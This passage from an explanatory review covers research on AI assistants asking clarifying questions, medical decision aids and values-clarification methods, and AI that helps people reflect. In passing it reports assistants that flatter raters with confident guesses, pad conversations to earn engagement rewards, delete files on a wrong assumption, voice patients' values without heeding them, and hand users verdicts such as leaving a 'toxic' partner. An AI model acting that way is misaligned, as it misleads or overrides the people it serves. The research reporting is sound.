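A prompt can also discourage questions. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four openly available models planning puzzles in which a robot knew only some of a person's goals. None of the models asked about the rest. However, the prompt required them to name all the goals at once, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do in ordinary conversation.

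Telling a model to ask isn't a reliable fix. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments in which prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information.

### Why training can favor a confident guess

Developers often train chat models by having people compare replies and rewarding the kind of reply they prefer. Su and Cardie suspect this is why models don't point out ambiguity. They argue that people rate a reply highly if it looks useful, and that a clarifying question doesn't yet give them anything to use, but they did not test this explanation.

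Training that scores single replies could teach a model to guess even when asking would lead to a better result. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a rater gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for anything else. If she scores only the next reply, a guess earns 0.5 on average and a question earns 0. If she scores the whole conversation and subtracts 0.1 for the interruption, a question that leads to the right answer earns 0.9.

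The problem is worse if the rater didn't write the request. She may not notice that it has two readings, or may not care which one the model picks. A confident guess can then earn full marks every time.

### Rewarding questions for what follows

The obvious remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user answers. In GATE (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues prompted existing models to interview people about their preferences, rather than training a model with a reward. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes how later researchers added a reward.

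STaR-GATE (2024) used conversations between a model and simulated users, and a second model, which knew what the user wanted, wrote an ideal final reply. The training favored the conversations that made this reply most probable. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated several users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question. They favored the clarifying question whose answers best helped the model work out what each user meant.

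CollabLLM (2025) simulated further turns of the conversation and rewarded the model for a mixture of task performance, efficiency and engagement. The paper also tested the model with real people on writing tasks. Rewarding engagement is risky because a model could earn the reward by prolonging a conversation the user would rather finish.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, uses a simpler reward. The researchers start with a complete description of what a user wants, remove part of it, and see how much the assistant can get back by asking. They tested the idea on image generation, where requests nearly always leave something out. Training works as follows:

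1. A language model takes a very detailed description of a photograph and splits it into separate details. Each comes with a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?"
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often. Another model turns the rest into a natural request.
3. The assistant sees only that request and asks questions one at a time. A user simulator with the full description answers them. Its instructions are to answer only what the assistant asks and never to volunteer anything.
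4. The assistant writes a new description based on the request and the answers. A judge model checks it for each hidden detail.
5. The assistant's reward is the share of hidden details that it recovered.

In symbols, the reward is:

u = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details. cᵢ is 1 if the new description passes the check for detail i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the detail's importance. For training, the researchers gave every detail the same weight, so an assistant that recovers six of eight hidden details earns 0.75. Weighting by importance gave nearly identical scores.

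An assistant could also earn this reward by guessing well. To favor good questions over good guesses, the program has the assistant attempt each request 32 times and compares each attempt with the average. Suppose two of the hidden details are that the grass is green and that there is a red barn in the distance. The assistant will include green grass in nearly every attempt without asking, so that detail gives no attempt an advantage. Only the attempts in which it asked about the background will include the barn, and they score above average.

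The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 78 photographs it had not seen in training, with a simulated user who answered everything, it recovered these shares of the hidden details:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

As the first row shows, training did not make the model better at guessing, so almost all of its improvement came from the conversation. Before training, asking added only 13 percentage points to what the model could guess, so most of its questions were wasted. After training, asking added about 65 points.

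In the second row, the program decided how many questions the assistant would ask. When the assistant could decide for itself, it tended to stop too early. With a user willing to answer everything, the trained model asked about 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, although it was allowed up to twice as many questions as details. The researchers also trained a second version, and across both versions and both kinds of simulated user, letting the assistant choose when to stop lowered recovery by 7 to 13 points. This is unsurprising, because the assistant never made that choice in training and so was never rewarded for making it well. The trained model still did much better than the untrained one, which seldom asked anything when it had the choice.

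The researchers trained the second version with simulated users who might quit at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask its most valuable questions first. This didn't help in the test with impatient users, where it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained only with patient users.

### The experiment with people

A simulator with access to the answers may be easier to question than a person, so the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment, with the plan recorded in advance, and analyzed 456 sessions with 76 people. They slightly relaxed one planned exclusion rule, which affected three participants. In each session, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image like it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, until the participant chose to stop and see the result. Everyone had three sessions with the trained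 assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order, and could earn a $2 bonus for good matches.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Improvement in the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gains are small, partly because people's first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. But the trained assistant roughly doubled them while asking fewer questions and finishing a minute and a half sooner. Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but there was no significant difference when they answered one or none, as one would expect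 if the benefit comes from the answers.

The assistant asked fewer questions partly by making each one longer. After adjusting for other differences, its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The researchers suspect that participants stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, but some may have stopped because long questions are more work. The better results suggest this extra work wasn't the only reason, but the time and word counts don't measure how tiring people found the questions.

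The experiment also did not test the assistant's main weakness, which is deciding when to stop, because the participant made that decision. Letting users decide may make sense in real products too, since a visible "just make it" button does not depend on the model's judgment.

Above all, the participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they knew what they wanted or could look, and the assistant only had to find it out. In the job letter example, this is like asking for the start date. The same training would not obviously help a user who hasn't decided whether to take the job, because there would be no complete description to hide parts of. The researchers say that uncertain and changing preferences need further experiments. The similarity scores also don't show whether people liked their pictures more.

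### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* rewards the assistant for what ends up in the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead rewards a question for making the user's true goal seem more probable to the model. The reward is:

R = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

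The program averages this over the words in a written statement of the goal. If the typical probability of each word rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the reward is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. If a pointless exchange distracts the model and the probability falls to 0.15, the reward is about −0.29. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is 0. The model therefore gets some practice in not asking, which the image assistant did not get.

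The researchers used this reward to train a very small model that watches another agent do simulated customer service and asks a question when something seems to be missing. They trained it on shopping tasks and tested it on shopping and airline tasks with five different agents. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the agents' average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%.

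The team also tried rewarding questions that another model judged to be good. With one of the agents, this matched the main method on shopping tasks. On airline tasks, success fell to 8%, compared with 14.3% for asking no questions and 17.3% for the main method. Questions that a model judges to be good can still fail to bring out useful information.

The gain of 3.7 points is much smaller than the jump from 27.7% to 78.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Recovering a detail only requires the assistant to learn it and write it down. In customer service, the agent also has to carry out the task, and these agents often failed at that. One of them succeeded 17.8% of the time with the trained questioner and 18% when it received the user's full request at the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it further.

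Both training methods require the user's true goal, which is known only in a simulation. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids this by looking for disagreement between models. It gives the same request to five language models and groups their answers by meaning. The request is probably clear if the answers mostly agree, but may be missing something if they vary widely. The program then tries out three possible questions with simulated replies and keeps the one that brings the five models closest to agreement. About 10,000 examples made this way were enough to train a single model that doesn't need the five-model comparison when it talks to users. On most measures, it matched or beat an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples.

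Disagreement among models is a good sign that a question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, but a weaker sign that a user has an unstated personal wish. Five models asked to write an acceptance letter might all produce the same polite page, which would show only that they share a default. Yang and colleagues partly guard against this by having a separate model check whether the request lacks essential information, and another settle any conflict between that check and the disagreement signal.

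A trained model also has to recognize requests that need no question. Li, Wu and Meng use one reward for how much a reply helps and another for whether the model was right to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained model asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they chose correctly. A high rate of asking is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, since a model can reach 100% by asking a question for every request.

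### Do models use the answers?

Asking users what they want is useful only if the answer affects what the assistant does. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested this in medicine, where a patient's stated wishes should affect the advice. He gave four models two cases based on real notes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. He either left each case as it was or added one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

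Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. (The article also gives this range as 3% to 7%, apparently the result of dividing by 4 twice.) For the eight kinds of statement that clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, while those of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so 75% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

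The choice of model often mattered more than the patient's wishes. When the patient made no statement, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. That difference was larger than the average change in any model's recommendations in response to a patient's statement.

This is a small pilot study, with one run per combination and ratings that the models gave themselves. It also has no standard for how far a recommendation should move. A doctor would not treat chest pain very differently because the patient prefers natural remedies. Some statements, such as a wish to be more involved in the decision, don't call for milder or stronger treatment at all, so including them lowers the average shift. More troubling, three of the four models' recommendations failed to move in the expected direction at least a quarter of the time, even though the models acknowledged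 the patient's values every time. An assistant could likewise write "since being near your father matters so much to you" and then give the same advice it would give anyone.

Basu tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to give more weight to the patient's values, and none had a statistically significant effect. When the model had to list those values before reasoning, it responded to them slightly less. When it had to score each treatment against them, its rating moved in the right direction for 62.5% of the clear statements in one case, up from 50%.

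Users' replies can also make a model's conclusions worse. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told models to ask questions about the robot puzzles before naming the person's goals, and another language model played the person. In puzzles about stacking blocks, asking raised the share of fully correct answers from Google's Gemma 4 from 13% to 42%. In puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5's share fell from 52% to 37%. After getting replies, models more often added goals that the person didn't have. Averaged over all the puzzles, Qwen3.5 did so 11% of the time without asking questions and 36% of the time after asking. Part of the problem was that the simulated person's replies were sometimes wrong. At other times it listed the goals outright, which made the puzzle too easy.

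In the customer service experiments, success rose from about 15% to over 21% as the researchers made the questioner ask more, then leveled off or fell. They think the extra exchanges distracted the agent. The gains stopped only when the questioner could ask more than 16 questions per task, whereas people in the image experiment answered fewer than five per session on average.

### OpenAI's rules on asking and assuming

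Developers also try to influence when models ask by writing rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats a wrong assumption about the user's goal as a safety risk, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Under the Spec, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

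This fits the company's advice to assume the user means the more likely Rochester but to ask before writing a Valentine's card. A model has even more reason to ask before deleting files that the user may not be able to recover.

The rule to ask is fairly weak, however. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an earlier version of the Model Spec, and OpenAI says users and developers can override guidelines. A company building a booking service could tell the model never to ask, and so could a user who hates interruptions.

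The words "when appropriate" also leave the hardest part, judging when to ask, to the model. Few people who ask an assistant to clean up their desktop would think to add that it mustn't delete anything. The agents in Huang and colleagues' tests rarely asked about unstated constraints like this one.

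## What do decision aids in medicine achieve?

In the experiment with photographs, the assistant had to find out something the participant already knew. Doctors often face a harder case, in which a patient must choose between treatments and doesn't yet know which one she wants. Medical researchers have run more than 200 randomized trials of tools meant to help such patients decide, and these trials are the largest body of evidence on helping people reflect.

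### Shared decision making

In *shared decision making*, a doctor and a patient choose a treatment together, based on the medical evidence and on what matters to the patient. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, divide the conversation into three parts:

- In *team talk*, the doctor explains that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. The suggested wording is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best".
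- In *option talk*, they compare the options and discuss how likely each benefit and harm is.
- In *decision talk*, the doctor says "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision" and helps the patient reach a choice that reflects her informed preferences.

They can go back and forth between these parts and may need more than one visit. The model allows for preferences that change along the way. *Shared Decision Making*, the 2012 paper that set out an earlier version, says that exploring what matters to patients depends on them developing informed preferences. An informed preference is close to a considered wish, but the patient reaches it herself, so nobody has to infer it.

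Elwyn and colleagues revised the model by consulting 19 experts, 153 members of groups interested in the subject, and 316 doctors. Fifty-nine percent of the doctors agreed that it could be helpful in practice. Only seven of the group members described themselves as patients. The consultation shows that the model is fairly easy to understand, but it didn't test whether patients make better decisions when doctors follow the model.

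Doctors don't always give the three parts equal time. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* reports on meetings where cancer specialists discussed a case with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of the classified remarks, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. In *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations*, clinicians said they don't separate option talk from decision talk. Combining them may work well when a doctor asks what matters to the patient as each option comes up, but it also makes that question easy to leave out.

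Some patients become anxious when they hear there are alternatives, and worry that the doctor will leave them to decide alone. Elwyn and colleagues reply that good shared decision making addresses this worry, because a patient can be fully informed without taking all the responsibility for the decision.

### What a decision aid contains

A *decision aid* is a pamphlet, video or website that supports this conversation. At a minimum, it states the decision, sets out the options with evidence about their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out which of these matter most to her. It is meant to supplement the consultation, not replace it. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, quotes Maureen Smith, whose husband had to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer. Each specialist discussed only their own treatment, and nobody compared the two until the couple used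 decision aids.

One decision aid was designed for pregnant women who had already had one caesarean and were planning their next birth, where the main options were a vaginal birth or another caesarean. It used decision analysis, in which a woman indicates how good or bad she considers the possible outcomes and a program calculates which option best fits her answers. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) includes a 2007 trial of the aid with 742 women. The aid made women less uncertain about the decision, and more of them had a vaginal birth.

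Most patients never see a decision aid. According to *Patient decision aids for antidepressant use in pregnancy*, the body that issues treatment guidance in Britain recommends high-quality decision aids, but doctors there don't routinely use them, partly because researchers have evaluated few of them.

### Results from 209 trials

The most comprehensive evidence is a Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including ones about heart treatment, cancer screening and joint replacement. Each compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of medical guidelines, material on another topic, or nothing.

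| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Uncertainty about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
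| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

The certainty ratings express how confident the reviewers are in each estimate. They are confident that patients learn more, though the gain is little more than one extra right answer on a ten-question test. They are less confident about choices that match patients' values, because only a small share of the trials measured this, according to Cochrane's summary for the public, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*. The evidence has improved since the previous edition of the review, in which Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) had only ten such trials and rated the evidence as low quality.

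A ratio of 1.75 doesn't show how many patients made a matching choice, but *Evidence Profile Q1*, from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario (RNAO), gives the totals. With a decision aid, 2,199 of 4,860 people (about 45%) made an informed choice that matched their values, compared with 1,247 of 4,517 (about 28%) with usual care. RNAO estimates that 20 more people in every 100 make such a choice if they have an aid. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the people who used an aid still didn't make such a choice. Results also varied a great deal between trials, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular aid.

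Decision aids added little to the length of consultations. When doctors and patients used one together, the consultation took 1.5 minutes longer on average. When patients used one beforehand, there was no clear difference, but only five trials with 420 people measured this. These figures leave out the time that patients spend with an aid at home.

Many of the trials also depended on what participants said about themselves. The reviewers couldn't tell from 161 of the 209 reports whether patients and staff knew who was getting the aid. Knowing that she received special help may be part of why a patient says she feels clearer about her values, but it is less likely to raise her score on a knowledge test.

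### What counts as a matching choice

To tell whether a choice matches someone's informed values, researchers need to measure both knowledge and values. One widely used questionnaire, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, was designed for screening tests. A choice counts as informed if the person scores well enough on knowledge and her decision agrees with her attitude to the test. For example, a woman who declines a test because she dislikes the idea of it has made an informed choice only if her knowledge score is also high enough.

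This way of counting makes the 1.75 hard to interpret. Suppose that 70% of people choose in line with their attitude whether or not they have an aid. Suppose also that 40% pass the knowledge test with usual care and 65% pass with an aid. If knowledge and matching are unrelated, the shares who make an informed, matching choice are:

- usual care: 0.70 × 0.40 = 28%
- decision aid: 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%

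The inputs are invented, but the results nearly match the real totals. So an aid could produce a difference of this size just by teaching people facts, without bringing anyone's choice closer to their attitude. The calculation doesn't show that this happened, and some trials used other measures. Teaching people facts is still worthwhile, because an attitude based on a misunderstanding is a poor guide to what someone would want on reflection.

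*Operationalising and Measuring Informed Choice in Healthcare*, an overview of 16 earlier reviews, found that no two of them defined informed choice in the same way. Studies also disagree about how much a patient must know to count as informed, and many that compare choices with values don't measure knowledge at all. Comparing choices with attitudes is also a problem if people form those attitudes while using the aid. If an aid made the test sound frightening, a woman might come to dislike the test and decline it, and the questionnaire would show that her choice fully matched her attitude.

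### Methods of values clarification

Every decision aid is supposed to help with *values clarification*, which means sorting out what matters to a person in a given decision. Some aids only describe the options vividly enough for patients to imagine living with them, or encourage patients to think about what matters. Witteman and colleagues call these methods implicit. Explicit methods require the patient to do something, such as fill in a worksheet or talk through a list of topics.

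The simplest exercise is a list of *pros and cons*. The patient writes down the advantages and disadvantages of each option, or marks the ones on a prepared list that matter to her. The exercise is quick, and she can add any point she likes, but she still has to weigh a long list in her head.

In a *rating* exercise, a patient moves a slider or picks a number to show how important each feature of a treatment is to her. She can rate everything as very important, but then her answers don't help her choose. *Ranking* prevents this by making her put the features in order. But the order doesn't show how much more she cares about one feature than another. If she ranks pain relief above a short recovery, she might care ten times as much about it or only slightly more.

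*Forced tradeoffs* show how much of one thing a patient would give up for another. She might divide 100 points among the features of a treatment. Or she might choose repeatedly between pairs of invented treatments, such as one with better pain relief and one with a shorter recovery, and software estimates from her choices how much each feature matters to her. In one version, called adaptive conjoint analysis, the software picks later comparisons based on her earlier answers.

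Another kind of tradeoff exercise estimates the smallest benefit for which a patient would accept a treatment. Suppose she would accept a harsh treatment that raises her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The tool lowers the benefit to 8 points, then 6, then 4, until she refuses. If she refuses at 4, avoiding the side effects is worth between 4 and 6 percentage points of survival to her.

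The choice of exercise can affect what seems to matter to people. In a 2013 trial about prostate cancer screening, listed by Witteman and colleagues, rating and ranking made men more likely to name the chance of dying as the most important feature, while choosing between invented tests made them slightly less likely to do so. Neither method changed how many intended to have the screening. The shift in the men's answers about what mattered most resembles the preference reversals among the Las Vegas gamblers.

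### Calculating the best fit

*Multicriteria analysis* goes further than the other methods by calculating how well each option fits a patient's answers about what matters to her.

Suppose a man with a painful knee is choosing between a knee replacement and continued treatment with medication and physiotherapy. He cares about pain relief, avoiding serious complications and a short recovery. The tool first scores each option on each feature, where 0 is the worst result under consideration and 100 is the best. The scores here are invented, but a real tool would base them on medical evidence.

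The patient then sets the weights. In one method, *swing weighting*, he chooses which improvement from worst to best matters most to him and gives it 100 points. He rates the others against it. Suppose he gives 100 points to pain relief, 60 to avoiding complications and 40 to a short recovery. Dividing each by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Feature | Weight | Knee replacement | Medication and physiotherapy |
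|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 0.5 | 90 | 40 |
| Avoiding complications | 0.3 | 60 | 90 |
| Short recovery | 0.2 | 20 | 90 |

The score for each option is the sum of weight times performance:

- knee replacement: (0.5 × 90) + (0.3 × 60) + (0.2 × 20) = 67
- medication and physiotherapy: (0.5 × 40) + (0.3 × 90) + (0.2 × 90) = 65

The tool would tell him that a knee replacement fits his values slightly better. If he then gives a short recovery 50 points instead of 40, perhaps because he has just remembered that his wife can't drive, the knee replacement falls to about 64.8, and medication and physiotherapy rise to about 66.2. Few people can rate their values precisely enough to rule out a change of ten points, so the tool should tell him that the options are nearly tied. This would also show him that the length of his recovery is worth thinking about before he decides.

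The method asks the patient to weight the features of the treatments, then recommends the treatment it infers he would prefer. Unlike a patient preference predictor, which relies mostly on data about other people, it uses answers he gave for this decision. He can also see which answers led to the result and change it. But the calculation assumes that the tool's list of features is complete. If he dreads general anesthetics and the list doesn't mention them, the recommendation doesn't take this into account. The calculation also assumes that strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another, which is wrong for someone who would refuse an operation however much pain it relieved.

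### How much do values exercises add?

Witteman and colleagues reviewed 33 articles with trials of 43 explicit methods. They compared each method with an implicit one or with none, and included only studies that tested it separately from the rest of the decision aid. Across the 11 trials that reported how many people made a choice that conflicted with their stated values, explicit methods reduced that share by 4 percentage points. They also slightly reduced *decisional conflict*, a measure of how uncertain and uncomfortable someone feels about a decision.

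About 4 in 100 people avoid a mismatched choice because of the exercise, much less than the 20 in 100 for decision aids as a whole. The two figures use different measures, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of decision aids comes from clear information about the options. The exercise takes only a few minutes, so it could still be worth including, particularly in a decision about major surgery.

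Multicriteria analysis did better than the other methods at producing choices that matched people's values. Part of this advantage may be circular, as Witteman and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a program tells a patient that surgery best fits her ratings, and researchers then check whether her choice fits them. She will pass if she follows the recommendation, even if she gave the ratings without much thought.

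Experiments from 2020 are consistent with this explanation. Adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating what mattered to them made them feel less conflicted but did not improve the match between their values and their choices. When the tool also showed which operation fitted their ratings, the match improved. However, the full review found no significant difference between methods that show people what their values imply and methods that don't. Methods that explicitly made people face tradeoffs also did no better than others.

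Open discussion, which many doctors would consider the ideal, did not have strong results. In one trial with 99 people with advanced cancer, it improved communication about future care but increased distress. Witteman and colleagues infer from the results that an unhurried, high-quality conversation may be hard to have in practice. Their main findings depend heavily on hypothetical decisions, like those in the colon cancer experiments.

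A newer review is more skeptical. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026), written for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, covers 50 studies of exercises that measure preferences in numbers. Only nine were randomized trials, and only ten enrolled patients who were making the decision at the time. Of the seven studies that compared an exercise with another approach and measured decisional conflict, three found that the exercise reduced it. The reviewers call the evidence on effectiveness "sparse and mixed" and don't recommend any one method.

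They also could not confirm that people make choices that better fit their preferences when a tool tells them more about those preferences. Eleven studies compared people's choices with those predicted from their answers, but only two recorded people's intentions both before and after the exercise. In the other nine, a good match might only mean that people had already decided and gave answers that fit their decision.

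The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Van Til and colleagues considered the studies one by one because they were too different to combine, and the average study had 156 participants. If an exercise reduced the share of patients making a mismatched choice from 20% to 16%, a trial would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Small trials will usually miss an effect of that size, so we would expect mixed results whether the exercises have a small benefit or none.

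The exercises take from under three minutes to more than half an hour. Most patients described them as useful and easy enough, but some felt overloaded with information or misunderstood what the exercise was for. People could add a feature of their own in only three of the 50 studies, so a patient with an unusual concern would usually have had to raise it with the doctor.

### Why regret may not change

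If decision aids lead to better choices, patients might regret those choices less. In the Cochrane review, regret was 1.23 points lower with an aid, but the margin of error was from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. This is reassuring because learning more about the options they turned down could have made patients regret their choice more.

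Regret is a poor test of whether a choice was right for someone, because it depends on what happens afterwards, and people see only how the option they chose turned out. A man may understand the risks of an operation, choose it for reasons he still accepts, and regret it because he had a rare, serious complication. Another may choose the same operation because he misread a leaflet, recover well and never regret it.

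People also come to accept what they have chosen, just as parents and people without children may both be glad of their choices. So low regret among people who used an aid and people who didn't doesn't show that both groups chose equally well.

The timing of the measurement may matter too. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which a values exercise reduced regret only after a year, and they recommend measuring regret late enough to detect such effects.

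### Comparing decision aids with predictors

Every trial in the Cochrane review compared an aid with usual care, so the results can't show whether patients do better with an aid than with an accurate prediction of what they would want. Usual care is a fairly low standard, since in some trials it meant receiving no information about the decision. A computer that simply told each patient which option similar patients had preferred might also do better than usual care.

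The trials do suggest a problem for predictors trained on ordinary medical records. In the 2017 edition of the review, people who used decision aids were 12% less likely than those under usual care to choose a blood test for prostate cancer, and 65% more likely to start a new diabetes medication. If half of men would have the blood test under usual care, about 44% would have it after using an aid. A predictor trained on the choices of men under usual care would overestimate how many informed men want the test, however much data it had.

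The aids themselves may have pushed people toward certain choices. An aid that describes six harms of a test and one benefit will probably put people off the test. Van Til and colleagues cite guidance that the features in a values exercise should be balanced so that no option has an unfair advantage, but there is no neutral count of benefits and harms to check the balance against. So a change in what people choose doesn't by itself show that their choices have moved closer to their considered wishes.

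A trial could compare the approaches by giving patients who face the same decision an aid, a prediction of their preference, or both. Researchers would record what the patients understood, what they chose, and whether they still agreed with their reasons a year later. In the group that received both, half could see the prediction before using the aid and half afterwards. The difference between the halves would show how far the prediction had influenced their thinking.

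## Can an AI system help people reflect without deciding for them?

A team can spend months writing a decision aid for prostate cancer screening because many men face that choice, but nobody will write one for a woman deciding whether to accept a job offer when her partner is reluctant and her father is sick. A language model could ask her about these things without a designer having prepared for her case, though it could just as easily tell her what to do.

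Suppose she asks the assistant, "Should I take the job?" An assistant that only gives advice might reply, "With your father ill and your partner against it, I'd turn it down. Here's a polite refusal." The answer is reasonable and she may be grateful for it, but the assistant has decided for her how much her father, her partner and her career should count.

An assistant helping a woman reflect on a job offer in another city would start by asking why she applied. She says she has been bored for two years. The assistant then names the tradeoff: "The new job might fix that, but you'd see your father once a month instead of most days." She says that settles it and she'll stay. The assistant raises the strongest reason to go, that she may be just as bored next year and have no offer. She answers that she never really wanted the job. The assistant points out that this doesn't fit with what she said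 on Monday, when she was comparing apartments in the new city. She admits that she doesn't know what she wants, and the assistant suggests waiting: "They need an answer by Friday. Would it help to talk to your father first?"

The second assistant still influenced her by choosing what to raise and when. But she supplied most of the reasons, and she can reject any of its points without rejecting a recommendation.

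### Clarifying values and judging them

*Who's in Charge?* makes a similar distinction. The study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's assistant during one week in December 2025. One scale measured the potential for an assistant's values to displace the user's. A conversation scored "none" if the assistant helped the user clarify her own values and offered several perspectives. It scored "moderate" if she regularly used the assistant as a judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she was a good person, and "severe" if she systematically handed her moral judgments over to it.

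According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases, 1 in 210 were moderate and 1 in 70 were mild. These rates include conversations about programming, where the problem hardly arises. The researchers also measured the potential for distorted beliefs and for actions that don't reflect the user's values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% for education and career, though that category presumably includes a lot of homework and résumés.

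In one severe pattern, the assistant labeled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they wanted from a relationship. The users nearly always asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely objected to the answers.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't her own. Those signs included expressions of regret, which partly explains the low ratings. But the pattern also suggests that people often rate a conversation before they experience its consequences.

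This matters because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. The researchers tested a *preference model*, which scores replies by how good people are likely to find them, on 360 invented prompts that encouraged an assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so this model did not push the assistant toward either giving verdicts or helping people reflect.

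The study measured the potential for harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what happened next. A user who asks whether she was wrong may only want an opinion to argue with. The automatic ratings were also fairly rough. Over 95% were within one step of a human's rating, but on a four-step scale this means that "mild" counts as agreeing with "moderate". In the test with invented prompts, the grading model sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", which doesn't help anyone think.

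It can also be unclear what counts as distorting someone's values when those values are unsettled. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job, who talks to Claude and begins to put titles or pay above the creative fulfillment she actually values. This would be a distortion if she had a settled view, but if she was still working out what she valued, an observer couldn't easily tell a distortion from a change of mind.

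### What people leave out on their own

People who want a verdict may believe they have already thought enough. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to write about a decision, such as whether to have children, buy a house or move to another city. A chatbot introduced the topic and encouraged people to give details but otherwise stayed passive.

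The researchers then coded each text with a framework they call PROBE. *Breadth* is how many of seven kinds of thought appear in the text: beliefs, difficulties, feelings, intentions, experiences, other people's perspectives, and insights from the past that bear on the decision. *Depth* is the share of thoughts that the writer backs up with a reason or detail. For example, "The housing market is so expensive right now" has no elaboration, while the same writer's remark that renting is hard includes a reason, which is that many landlords refuse pets.

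On average, participants covered 3.2 of the seven kinds, and nobody covered all seven. About 80% elaborated fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated the breadth of their reflection at 3.9 out of 5 and its depth at 4.0. Few mentioned any gaps, although 80% said they would have liked support from the chatbot.

The researchers conclude that people overestimated how broad and deep their reflections were. This is plausible, but a self-rating of 4 out of 5 and a count of 3 out of 7 are on different scales, and nobody has shown that a good decision needs all seven kinds of thought. One participant wrote that her husband has a terminal illness and they would have no time for a child. She may not need to consider five other angles. The framework also measures only what people typed in a short session, and some may have been thinking about the decision for years.

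### An agent that looks for gaps

The same group built a chatbot to fill such gaps by getting people to draw on their "head, heart, and gut" (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026, *Reflecti-Mate*). They recruited 128 people facing a major decision, such as quitting a job or getting divorced. Each person wrote down their thoughts alone and then talked to one of two chatbots for at least ten turns.

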